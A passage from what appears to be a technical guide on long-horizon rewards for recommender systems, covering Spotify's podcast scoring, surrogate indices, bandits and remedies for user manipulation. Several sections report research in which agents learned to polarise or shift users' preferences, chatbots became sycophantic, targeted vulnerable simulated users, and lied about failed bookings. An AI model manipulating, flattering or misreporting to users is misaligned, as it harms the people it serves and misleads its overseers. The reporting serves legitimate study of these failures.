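$$Q = P(\text{play} \mid \text{recommended}) \times (1 + \text{expected return days})$$

Return days are the days a user plays a show again in the 59 days after first playing it. A show that 10% of users would try and then play on two more days scores $0.10 \times 3 = 0.3$. A show that only 6% would try but then play on nine more days scores $0.06 \times 10 = 0.6$. The researchers estimated return days from everyone who had discovered a show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier, which gave them far more data than the recommendations alone would have.

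The first live test used a banner on the home screen in twelve markets. Editors in each market picked between 3 and 74 shows. Each user received one recommendation during a single week, and the researchers followed listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, all the rules in the test chose the same show. Among the rest, the long-run rule produced fewer first plays than the rule that maximised them, but 32% more days of listening to the recommended show, along with the 81% rise in minutes. Median minutes also rose by more than 80%, so the gain did not come from just a few devoted listeners.

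The second test ran for nine weeks on a row of suggestions near the top of the home screen, with tens of thousands of eligible shows. In the eighth week, users in the long-run group spent 1.7% more time on podcasts across the whole app. The number of users who made a lasting discovery rose by 5.4%. A discovery counted as lasting if the user played the new show on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The effect on weekly listening took many weeks to develop, so a team that stopped the test early would have underestimated it.

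For shows that users already know, the researchers proposed counting only the change in listening that the recommendation causes. Suppose a daily listener has a 90% chance of playing a news podcast today with a reminder and 88% without one, and that playing it today adds two listening days in total. The reminder is worth $0.02 \times 2 = 0.04$ days. For someone who has mostly stopped listening to a show, the chances might be 15% and 3%, and a play might add seven days, so the reminder is worth $0.12 \times 7 = 0.84$ days. A recommender that only predicted plays would choose the news podcast. Maystre and colleagues tested the method for new shows on live users but had only offline evidence for this extension.

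### Predict the late outcome from early signals

Spotify's score assumes that a recommendation affects later listening only by getting someone to try the show. If so, people who try it after seeing a banner should return as often as similar people who found it by searching. The banner test supported the assumption, because the model's long-term predictions matched the results almost perfectly.

A surrogate index makes the same kind of assumption about several early signals at once. Using old data, the team fits a model that predicts the late outcome $Y$ from early signals $S$ and what it knew about the user beforehand, $X$. It then uses the prediction in place of the outcome:

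$$\hat{Y} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

For this forecast to measure the effect of a recommendation $A$ correctly, $A$ must affect the late outcome $Y$ only through the early signals $S$. That is, once the team knows $S$ and the user's background $X$, knowing $A$ adds nothing to the forecast ($Y \perp A \mid S, X$). The relation between $S$ and $Y$ must also be the same in the old data as under the new policy.

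Suppose that, in the old data, keen listeners, who play a new show on at least three days in the first week, average 20 listening days over two months, and everyone else averages 4. Under the current policy, 30% of people become keen listeners, for an average of $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 4 = 8.8$ days. A new policy raises that share to 40%, so the index predicts 10.4 days. But it does so by recommending short series that end in the second week, and their keen listeners average only 8 days. The true average is then $0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 4 = 5.6$ days, which is worse than under the current policy even though the index rose. This reversal is known as the surrogate paradox. Adding the number of remaining episodes to the model would fix this index, but the team would have to anticipate the problem.

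### Update beliefs as outcomes arrive

A surrogate index treats its early forecast as if it were the outcome. Zhang and colleagues describe a Spotify bandit that keeps track of how uncertain the forecast is and revises it as more days of listening come in. It has three parts:

- A prior belief about each new show, learned from the complete 60-day records of older shows.
- A Bayesian filter, which combines that belief with whatever part of the new show's record has arrived. Spotify's application uses more than 50 intermediate outcomes.
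- Thompson sampling, a rule that draws one plausible value for each show from the current beliefs and recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain values sometimes draw high, so the bandit keeps trying them.

Suppose older shows suggest that a new one will average 6 listening days per user, with a standard deviation of 3. After a week, early listening data gives a forecast of 10 days, with a standard error of 2. Weighting the two figures by the inverse of their variances gives an estimate of about 8.8 days, with a standard deviation of 1.7. After a month, the forecast is 9 days, with a standard error of 1. It replaces the first week's forecast because it includes the same data, and combining it with the original 6-day average gives an estimate of 8.7 days, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The bandit could already favour the show after a week, while still trying others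 that might turn out better.

McDonald and colleagues (2023) introduced the algorithm in an earlier paper, also called *Impatient Bandits*. In simulations with 200 podcast shows, they compared it with waiting for the full reward and with optimising a proxy available on the second day. Waiting did badly because the bandit had nothing to learn from until the first complete outcomes arrived. The proxy performed similarly to the algorithm for about a month, then did worse. In a later live test at Spotify, Zhang and colleagues also found a significant benefit from using partial outcomes, and the company now uses the idea in production.

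The method helps more when early behaviour is more informative about the final reward. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the mutual information between the partial records and the final rewards, which is how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If listening in the first weeks doesn't help predict the rest, recommending the show to more users won't solve the problem. The method also assumes that listening develops similarly for new and old shows, so its predictions for a show with an unusual format could be wrong for weeks.

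### Reward a quick return

Some teams optimise the time until a user comes back. The obvious reward is the number of hours until the next visit, with a minus sign, but it has two faults. Heavy users come back quickly whatever the app shows them, and someone who never returns has no finite score. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, handle both in a system for video search on Kuaishou. They divide the gap before a user's next search by that user's own typical gap, specifically the 60th percentile of past gaps, and turn the result $\tilde g$ into a reward:

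$$r = (1 - \text{reformulated}) \times \left[\,0.5\, e^{-\tilde g / T} + 0.5 \times \text{searched next day}\,\right]$$

Each named quantity is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $T$ sets how fast the reward fades. With $T = 1$, the reward is $0.5 \times 0.61 + 0.5 = 0.80$ for a user who comes back in half the usual time and also searches the next day, and 0 for a user who never returns.

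The reward is also 0 when a user rephrases the search. Without this rule, the most disappointed users would produce the highest rewards, because they search again within seconds. The rule applies only to follow-up searches that the system recognises as related, so a user who gives up and immediately searches for something different can still produce a high reward.

The agent chooses how much weight the ranking gives each predicted response, such as a click or a long view. It treats each search as a separate decision, so only the reward accounts for the longer horizon. A model predicts that reward for each ranked list, and the training objective adds the prediction to an engagement score and penalties for irrelevant results.

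Zhou and colleagues ran the system on 10% of Kuaishou's search traffic for two months and compared it with an agent optimised for engagement. Reformulated searches fell by 0.319%, clicks per result shown rose by 0.136% and watch time rose by 0.611%. The gap in retention kept widening over the 60 days, which is a good reason to run such tests for months. The test compared whole systems, so we can't tell how much the reward contributed. Removing the satisfaction reward sharply lowered retention in offline tests, but those tests used a simulator to predict retention.

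The equal weights on the gap and the next-day search are also less well supported than they look. The researchers chose these weights because they gave the highest combined correlation between the reward and its two components. That balances the components, but it does not show that either measures satisfaction. Asking a sample of searchers whether they found what they wanted would be a better check.

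### Credit a whole session

A music stream involves many more decisions per visit than a search, and track order can matter, so a session return is a natural choice. But it creates a problem for an agent that learns from logs. Suppose a logged session contains a quiet track followed by several songs the listener loved. The quiet track should get credit for those songs only if the new policy would also have played them next.

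Matveev and colleagues therefore correct for later choices as well as the current one. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender weighted each example by a single ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Matveev and colleagues multiply the ratios for up to ten consecutive tracks:

$$\omega = \prod_{\tau=t}^{t+9} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_\tau \mid x_\tau)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_\tau \mid x_\tau)}$$

Here $a_\tau$ is the track at step $\tau$ and $x_\tau$ is the listening history before it. Small differences compound, so ten ratios of 1.2 multiply to 6.2, and ten ratios of 0.8 multiply to 0.11. A few sessions could then dominate training, so the researchers cap the product at 0.5. Because the cap is so low, the correction mainly reduces the weight of sessions that the new policy would be unlikely to produce.

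They trained the agent on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service, and held out the last week for testing. The table gives their estimates of return per session, which combine reweighted logs with a model of listeners' responses. The actual return per session in the logs was 0.586.

| Training method | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Predict the next track | 0.605 |
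| Predict the next track that the user liked or finished | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 0.613 |
| REINFORCE, one ratio | 0.625 |
| REINFORCE, ten ratios | 0.631 |

The correction seems to matter more than the choice of REINFORCE, since the uncorrected version does worse than imitating choices that went well. But all of these figures are offline estimates, and the researchers did not run a live test, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When they used only their model of listeners, REINFORCE still came first, but narrowly (0.5395 to 0.5384), and every new policy appeared worse than the logged sessions.

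The reward also leaves out what happens after a session ends. A session here is an unbroken run of recommended tracks, so if a recommendation inspires someone to search for the artist, the session ends and the recommendation gets no credit for what the person plays next. No session return measures whether the listener comes back the next day.

### When tastes change more slowly than the test

All these methods assume that a good recommendation will show its value within the session or, at most, a couple of months. Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto questions this in *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). In Knight's economic model, people need some exposure to a style before they enjoy it, but too much exposure makes it stale. Dean and Morgenstern's model of changing preferences does not include boredom from overexposure.

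In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight imagines a recommender testing early hip-hop on disco fans in 1978. Few of them like it at first, so the recommender drops it, although many would have come to love it. The forecast of low engagement is accurate, but dropping the music ensures that nobody acquires the taste.

A short test can easily favor the option that does worse over a longer period. Suppose listeners finish 20% of the first ten songs they hear in a new style, 40% of the next ten and 70% after that, while they finish 50% of songs in a familiar style. After 20 songs, the new style averages only 30%, so a test that ends there favors the familiar style. The new style's average reaches 50% at 40 songs and is higher from then on, at least until listeners get bored.

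Knight distinguishes this short-sightedness from the error of treating engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignoring the platform's own influence on taste. A platform that makes this error can settle into what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which it accurately predicts how people will respond to its recommendations but never observes how they would respond to different ones. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a platform that alternates between a good item it has overplayed and a mediocre one, without discovering that a rest would restore the good item's appeal.

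In the model, moderate prediction errors can make listeners better off in the long run. They give listeners a break from their favourites and give unfamiliar styles the repeated exposure they need. Larger errors do harm because the platform loses too much information about what people like. Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could also introduce variety deliberately.

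This is theory, with 1,000 simulated trials and no data on real subscribers. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) also models musical taste as changing with each encounter, but neither model establishes how common the trap is. Salvador reports that discovery of new shows rose by up to 14.3% in Spotify's recent tests of a podcast recommender called GLIDE. That is encouraging about variety, but the tests did not measure whether people had been growing bored.

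Knight recommends longer evaluation, an explicit model of familiarity, and more exploration than looks optimal in a single test. A longer horizon alone corrects only the short-sightedness, so a platform that mistakes boredom for low quality can still do so for years.

### Retention as value and as habit

Long-run rewards usually measure whether users come back, so their worth depends on why users do so. One interpretation is that users return because they find the platform valuable. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platforms care about engagement as a means to an end and would choose retention over it if they had to pick. The items with the highest predicted engagement are often clickbait, spam or scams, which attract people and then disappoint them, and low-quality content typically hurts retention. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues supports this interpretation, because its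 users leave once the downsides of a session outweigh the benefits.

Retention may instead reflect habit. *Ranking by engagement* also observes that sensitive content often increases both engagement and retention. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that opening the app is a reflective decision, but someone who opens it every time they wait in a queue is acting mostly out of habit. Notifications and a lack of alternatives can also bring back people who would rather do something else.

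Return counts can't show which of the two readings is right. In the two-video example, a user makes 3.3 visits on average if the app always shows B, and 2 if it always shows A. B would lead by the same margin even if only 10% of the people who click on it were satisfied, rather than 80%.

Habit is a more plausible explanation for some kinds of return than for others. Choosing a particular podcast on nine separate days takes more intention than opening an app after a notification, so Spotify's outcome is better evidence of value than a count of active days. A team that rewards active days can at least count unprompted visits separately and ask a random sample of returning users whether they meant to come and were glad they did. If returns rise while those answers get worse, habit probably explains the increase.

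### Rules for picking a horizon

- Use the shortest horizon at which the winner stops changing. Take finished experiments and rank the options by their results after a day, a week, a month and as long as the data last. If the ranking at one week usually matches the ranking at two months, a one-week reward will do.
- State the horizon in days or items as well as giving $\gamma$, and check how many lapsed users come back without help.
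- If a late outcome belongs clearly to one recommendation, such as returning to a show, give a bandit a long-run reward. Use a sequential agent when the order of items matters and the logs contain enough similar sequences to learn from.
- For new items, learn from partial outcomes, provided that older items with complete records resemble them.
- Keep measuring the real outcome for a random group of users after every change of policy, and refit the surrogate index when its forecasts drift away from the results.
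- Don't extend the horizon further than the target requires. A longer one adds noise and gives the agent more incentive to change users' preferences.
- Where tastes take longer to form than any test can last, reserve a minimum share of recommendations for unfamiliar items, and do not let a small loss in a short test eliminate it.

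## Predict what the agent will learn to do under the reward

An agent can raise its return by finding items that suit users better, or by changing users so that they are easier to satisfy. A click counts the same in both cases, so the reward alone does not show which strategy produced it. Before training, a team has to work out which strategy its reward, horizon and learning method will favour.

### When changing users pays

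Take an app whose users always come back, so retention plays no part. An ordinary session brings 0.30 clicks per user. The app could instead open with a priming clip, perhaps an alarming video about a celebrity feud. The clip earns only 0.10 clicks in that session, but it leaves people curious about the feud and lifts the click rate to 0.50 in every later session. Over $T$ sessions the expected clicks are

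$$0.10 + 0.50\,(T-1) \;\text{ with the clip} \qquad\qquad 0.30\,T \;\text{ without it}$$

Priming and not priming earn the same total reward over two sessions, and priming earns more over three or more. An agent that counts reward from only one session never shows the clip. If each step is a session, an agent with a discount factor and no fixed end earns more discounted reward by priming once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5.

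Suppose the share of clicks that leave the user satisfied falls from 40% to 20%. Satisfied clicks per later session then fall from $0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.12$ to $0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.10$, although total clicks rise by two thirds. Rewarding satisfied clicks would therefore discourage the agent from recommending the clip.

That reward doesn't establish whether priming is good for users, though. If satisfaction stayed at 40%, satisfied clicks would rise to 0.20 per session, and an agent rewarded for them would also prime everyone whenever its return covered three or more sessions. The numbers could be the same whether the app had given people a good introduction to jazz or taught them to be content with celebrity feuds.

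### Simulated agents that changed their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it user tampering when an agent influences users' opinions to increase their later engagement. They distinguish an agent that could learn to tamper from one that has learned to. An agent has learned to tamper if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

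Their simulated agent makes 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing news source. Users become more attached to their own side when they see posts from the other, an effect included in the simulation because field studies had found something similar. The agent observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. It isn't told about the effect on users.

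The recommender learned to exploit the effect anyway. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter finding out their leaning, the second quarter mostly showing right-wing posts, and the second half showing left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist user centrist posts. The pattern also appeared with four users outside the training population.

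A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so the agent loses about 2.4 clicks by showing eight right-wing posts. If those posts raise the user's left-wing click rate to the simulation's ceiling of 75%, the agent gains up to 5.25 clicks over the last 15 posts. In practice, the agent earned only slightly more than a crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the agent kept converging on the polarising policy when a safer one was about as good. The small difference also suggests that ruling out such a policy might reduce the reward very little.

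*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how far recommendations moved simulated users. Each user's tastes are a point on a circle, and users behave more predictably near two points on it, so an agent gains by moving them there. The study scored the items users chose by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

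| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shift | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised agent had the highest engagement, but its users' final choices were worth about zero when judged by their initial preferences. The penalised agent did well on the last two scores partly because it was trained on the sum of all three. Its engagement was 30% lower than the unpenalised agent's and also lower than the short-sighted recommender's, a larger drop than the authors' phrase "slightly lower engagement" suggests.

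A real team cannot observe users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of users on logged choices. The model's estimates still ranked the policies correctly but understated the damage. The unpenalised agent's total score was estimated at 8.91, but the true score was 6.33.

Both studies predate 2025 and used simulated users in environments designed so that influencing users would increase the reward. They show that standard methods can learn to change users, but not that deployed recommenders do. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often harmful influence occurs in practice.

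Later work has mostly shown why shifts in users' opinions are hard to measure. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. If real users do this, simulations that assume passive users overstate how much opinions shift.

According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, a temporary campaign for one category of content can reveal an interest that the recommender had underestimated. If the recommender learns from the responses, users go on seeing and watching more of the category after the campaign ends. An analyst could easily mistake this for a change in users' tastes, but could check by keeping the campaign's data out of the recommender's updates for a random half of users. If the increase also lasts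 in that half, users' tastes have probably changed.

### Whether real recommenders plan far enough ahead

It is reasonable to doubt that deployed systems do anything like this. Pinterest's bandit counts reward only from the current request, and YouTube's early agent counted reward over only a few hours. Even an agent with a long horizon has to learn from very noisy outcomes, so it will struggle to discover that showing ten unpopular posts now will increase its reward next week.

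This is a good argument against expecting elaborate schemes, but simple optimisation can select for the same effects without planning. Dean and Morgenstern found that repetition alone can raise ratings. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-sighted recommender also pushed preferences towards the predictable region, though less strongly.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether an agent trained to ignore future rewards will still act to increase them. In the smallest test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should never cooperate, and when trained with plain REINFORCE it almost never did.

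Adding population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems, changed the result. This method trains many copies of an agent at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, even though no individual agent gave any weight to future rewards. Agents that had cooperated earlier were collecting higher rewards when the method compared them, so it copied them.

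Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even without this selection. In those runs the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore includes the benefit of the previous choice.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which users grow more interested in whatever they see, and users who like their recommendations visit more. Across 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so a check on an early, less accurate version could miss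 the problem.

Product teams select in a similar way when they test many versions and launch the winner. Suppose an engineer adds the priming clip to one of 20 versions for some unrelated reason. None of the agents optimizes beyond the current session, but the test lasts 20 sessions. The version with the clip gets $0.10 + 0.50 \times 19 = 9.6$ clicks per user, the others get 6.0, and the company launches the version with the clip. The horizon that matters is therefore the longest one in the process, including the A/B test and the review that decides which team's work succeeded.

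Noise limits this kind of selection too, so it will miss small effects. I expect it to favour changes in users that are large, quick or common to many items, such as a general taste for sensational headlines.

### How creators respond to a change of objective

Goodhart's law affects a recommender through creators as well as users. The agent can only choose from the catalogue, but creators change the catalogue when they learn what the platform rewards.

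YouTube originally designed its recommendations to get views. In 2012, it explained in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks without keeping viewers engaged, citing cleavage thumbnails as an example. It changed its suggested videos to favour time spent watching, and later did the same for search. YouTube said the search experiment led to "less clicking, more watching".

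Creators were already adapting, though sometimes to the wrong metric. Candler Blog's *Stats vs. Story* (2012) quotes a YouTube post about creators who had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one. YouTube told them this would not help, because it was optimising for how much a video contributed to a longer viewing session.

According to Business Insider, YouTube said that watch time grew by 50% a year after the switch. The company was growing anyway, so this figure does not measure the effect of the new objective. The search experiment is better evidence, but it shows only that people clicked less and watched more. It does not show that they valued the extra viewing, and YouTube did not assume so for long. Fortune (2019) reports that in 2016 the company changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, and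 that it later introduced two more internal metrics, total time on site and "quality watch time".

Facebook made a comparable change in January 2018, when it began to favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and shares among friends and family. It wanted to replace passive scrolling with conversation. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on leaked internal documents, that Facebook's own researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and shares. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed had also complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best.

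These documents are good evidence of what publishers told Facebook and what its researchers believed, but weaker evidence of how much effect the change had, because it applied to all publishers at once and left no comparison group. Neither the YouTube nor the Facebook case shows that users' underlying preferences changed, and neither objective depended on reinforcement learning.

Creators' adaptation is also very hard to see in an ordinary A/B test. If a new objective applies to 1% of users, a publisher gains almost nothing by writing for it. After a full launch, the same publisher has a strong incentive to adapt, so the catalogue gets worse in a way the test could not have shown. A team can anticipate some of this by asking which item that scores well under the new reward would be cheapest to produce.

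### What happened when chatbots trained on approval

Language models trained on users' reactions provide the best evidence so far, among deployed systems, of what happens when a system optimises for approval. They have more ways to please people than a recommender does, because they write their own text instead of choosing items from a catalogue.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions. In choosing this signal, the researchers found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They also trained a model to predict Love reactions, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users actually gave them.

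They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted Love, and gave each at least a million live prompts:

| Weight on Love (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in Love reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Helpfulness scores fell further as the reward's weight rose, and safety scores fell in both trained versions. The chatbot became noticeably more bubbly. With more weight on the reward, it also learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give a heart as they say goodbye.

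Because users were randomly assigned to the versions, the experiment shows that training on Love caused more Love reactions. The claim that people were more satisfied is based on the earlier correlations, which came from chatbots that had not been trained on Love. Only about one message in a thousand gets a Love reaction, so a 28% increase means fewer than three extra reactions per 10,000 messages, while the change in tone affects far more messages.

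On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and four days later started to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

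This account shows that the model became more sycophantic and that the company's usual metrics failed to prevent it. How much the thumbs ratings contributed is less certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. Its "early assessment" was that together these changes had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that affects a small share of conversations reaches many people.

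A high average reward can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist, and a minority of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when these users were only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

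The simulated users were designed to be easy to exploit, so this study doesn't establish how common such people are. But in any recommender, harm to every member of a 2% group changes an overall rate by at most two percentage points, and a gain among the other 98% can easily offset that.

### Remedies and what they miss

Here are several possible remedies applied to the priming clip over ten sessions. The satisfied-clicks row assumes that 40% of first-session clicks satisfy the user in either case.

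| What the agent counts | With the clip | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All clicks | 4.60 | 3.00 |
| Clicks in the current session only | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Satisfied clicks | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| Clicks, scoring later sessions as if the clip had changed nobody | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| Clicks, minus half of the increase that the clip caused | 3.70 | 3.00 |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why researchers disagree about short horizons. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for other influence. But it also makes the agent ignore long-term harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. The paper also proves that if a permanent change in the user raises the long-run average reward, a long enough horizon always makes that change worthwhile for the agent. No horizon is therefore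 safe against both problems. Short horizons can also fail to prevent influence in practice, as experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed. Chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned manipulation with horizons of only one or two steps. Extending the horizon to ten steps added little harm, perhaps because training became unstable.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring each action as if users' preferences had developed as they would under some default behaviour. The agent is still rewarded for recommending well, but it gets no extra reward for changing what people want. In the clip example, this method would score later sessions at 0.30 clicks instead of 0.50, so priming users would never increase the agent's total reward.

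A test of this method used the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Averaged over 100 runs, the method slowed preference drift but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in anything they saw. The method removes the agent's incentive to change users, but it doesn't prevent changes that happen as a side effect. It also depends on a simulation of how preferences would have developed, since experiments alone generally can't reveal this over several steps.

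Krueger and colleagues had tried a simpler idea, rotating recommenders among separate groups of users so that none would benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in their small tests, but Farquhar and colleagues found that it eventually led to more drift in the news simulation.

**Penalties.** A penalty for moving users away from a baseline, like the one in the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, has to be strong enough. If the penalty takes back a share $\lambda$ of the extra clicks, priming still pays once

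$$T - 1 > \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the behavior increases the agent's total reward once the horizon reaches four sessions instead of three. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the threshold is twelve sessions. A partial penalty only raises this threshold, so a team that lengthens the agent's horizon should check the penalty again.

**Limits on influence or on actions.** *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping both how far preferences may move from a baseline in a single step and the total over a period. A large reward can outweigh a penalty but not a cap. However, an agent that gets more reward by influencing users will tend to use as much influence as the caps allow. If the cap on the total is 1.0 and the clip shifts the click rate by 0.20, the agent can keep one user primed for five sessions without exceeding it.

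A team can also limit actions directly, by banning the clip or capping how often one theme may recur. This is often the most practical option because it needs no model of anyone's preferences, but the agent may find a substitute. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant that learned to lie about failed bookings. When they filtered such conversations out of the training data, it stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing ordinary safety data into training, up to three quarters of the total, also did little to prevent harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

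### Preferences that would have changed anyway

Most of these remedies need a baseline, and people's tastes change even without a recommender. Suppose a World Cup would have raised the click rate for football from 0.30 to 0.40 anyway. A penalty based on users' initial preferences would count this rise against the agent, which didn't cause it, and the agent would learn to hold back football just as people became interested. Kasirzadeh and Evans make the same objection to freezing a model of what a user likes, because someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would still see little of it.

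The obvious alternative is to ask how preferences would have developed without the recommender. Nobody can observe that for a person who has used the app for years, and it isn't clear what the person would have been doing instead. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a rough approximation. But a random feed is an odd substitute for life without the recommender, and in their own simulation it moved users' preferences away from where they started.

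Two years later, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that handle changing preferences in different ways, and found serious faults in all of them. Judging outcomes by what people want at the start can lock them into those preferences, or push a man who dreams of being a poet into a life he will hate. Judging by what they want at the end leaves the agent free to change their preferences. The most cautious rule allows influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user might come to hold. This rule prevents manipulation, but in several of their examples it also prevents the agent from doing anything.

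They also point out that the mathematics cannot always distinguish a harmful influence from a welcome one, because the same numbers can describe both. The clip and the introduction to jazz are an example. A strict penalty would block both, along with the repeated exposure that Knight thinks people need before they can enjoy an unfamiliar style. *Constructive Alignment* therefore makes the baseline depend on cultural and developmental context. A language-learning app exists to change its users, so it should allow more influence than a political news feed.

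A team can still make the choice less arbitrary. It can calculate the shift against two or three baselines and look more closely when the results differ. It can also ask users in advance which interests they would like to develop, and exempt those from the penalty. The limit should be stricter for beliefs about politics or health than for tastes in music, because mistakes there do more damage.

### Rehearse the training before using it on people

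Krueger and colleagues intended their small games as unit tests, quick checks that isolate one possible fault. A recommender team can build its own by adding a priming clip to a simulator and seeing whether the agent learns to use it. The test should run the full training process, including any population-based tuning and the rule for picking a winner, because those steps can lead the agent to act on an incentive it would otherwise ignore.

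One run is not enough, because a method that fails 60% of the time, as Q-learning did in its five runs, has a 40% chance of not failing in a single run. The chance that it fails in none of five runs is about 1%. It is also worth running a version in which the clip works on only 2% of simulated users, with their results reported separately.

A failure in simulation is a good reason to change the reward or the training method before going further. Passing is weaker evidence, because the real catalogue may contain priming items that nobody thought to simulate.

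## Screen candidate rewards on logged data

Logs record how real users responded to a real catalogue, so they can reveal faults in a reward that a simulator would miss, without exposing anyone to a new policy. They are more useful for ruling rewards out than for confirming them, because a new policy will favour items that the old one rarely showed.

### Why next-item accuracy is the wrong test

The usual offline test of a recommender is next-item prediction. Researchers hide the item each user chose next, have the system rank the catalogue from the user's earlier history, and give it credit if the hidden item comes near the top. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) describes tests on historical logs as the dominant approach in academic research and the first step in industry. For *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*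 (2022), Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues searched major conferences from 2017 to October 2022 and found that 22 of the 24 papers that tested a sequential reinforcement-learning recommender offline used next-item prediction.

Suppose the app with two videos logged 1,000 impressions. It showed A 800 times, for 240 clicks and 96 satisfied clicks, and B 200 times, for 40 clicks and 32 satisfied clicks. A recommender that always ranks A first correctly predicts 240 of the 280 clicked videos, or 86%, while one that always ranks B first gets 14%. If only satisfied clicks count, the first recommender still scores 75%, because the old policy showed A four times as often as B. But B satisfied users in 16% of its showings, compared with 12% for A.

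A next-item test therefore favours policies that resemble the old one, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent is supposed to find a better one. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (2026) describes an extreme case in educational software, where the platform or an assignment usually decides the next exercise, so a recommender can score well by learning the order of the course. The paper proposes measuring how much accuracy the course structure provides without personalisation, and looking separately at the steps where someone departs from the sequence. A video app could similarly separate autoplayed videos from those that users picked.

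Items absent from the log cause a related error. A system gets no credit for recommending something the user would have loved but never saw. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can favour systems that recommend popular items more aggressively.

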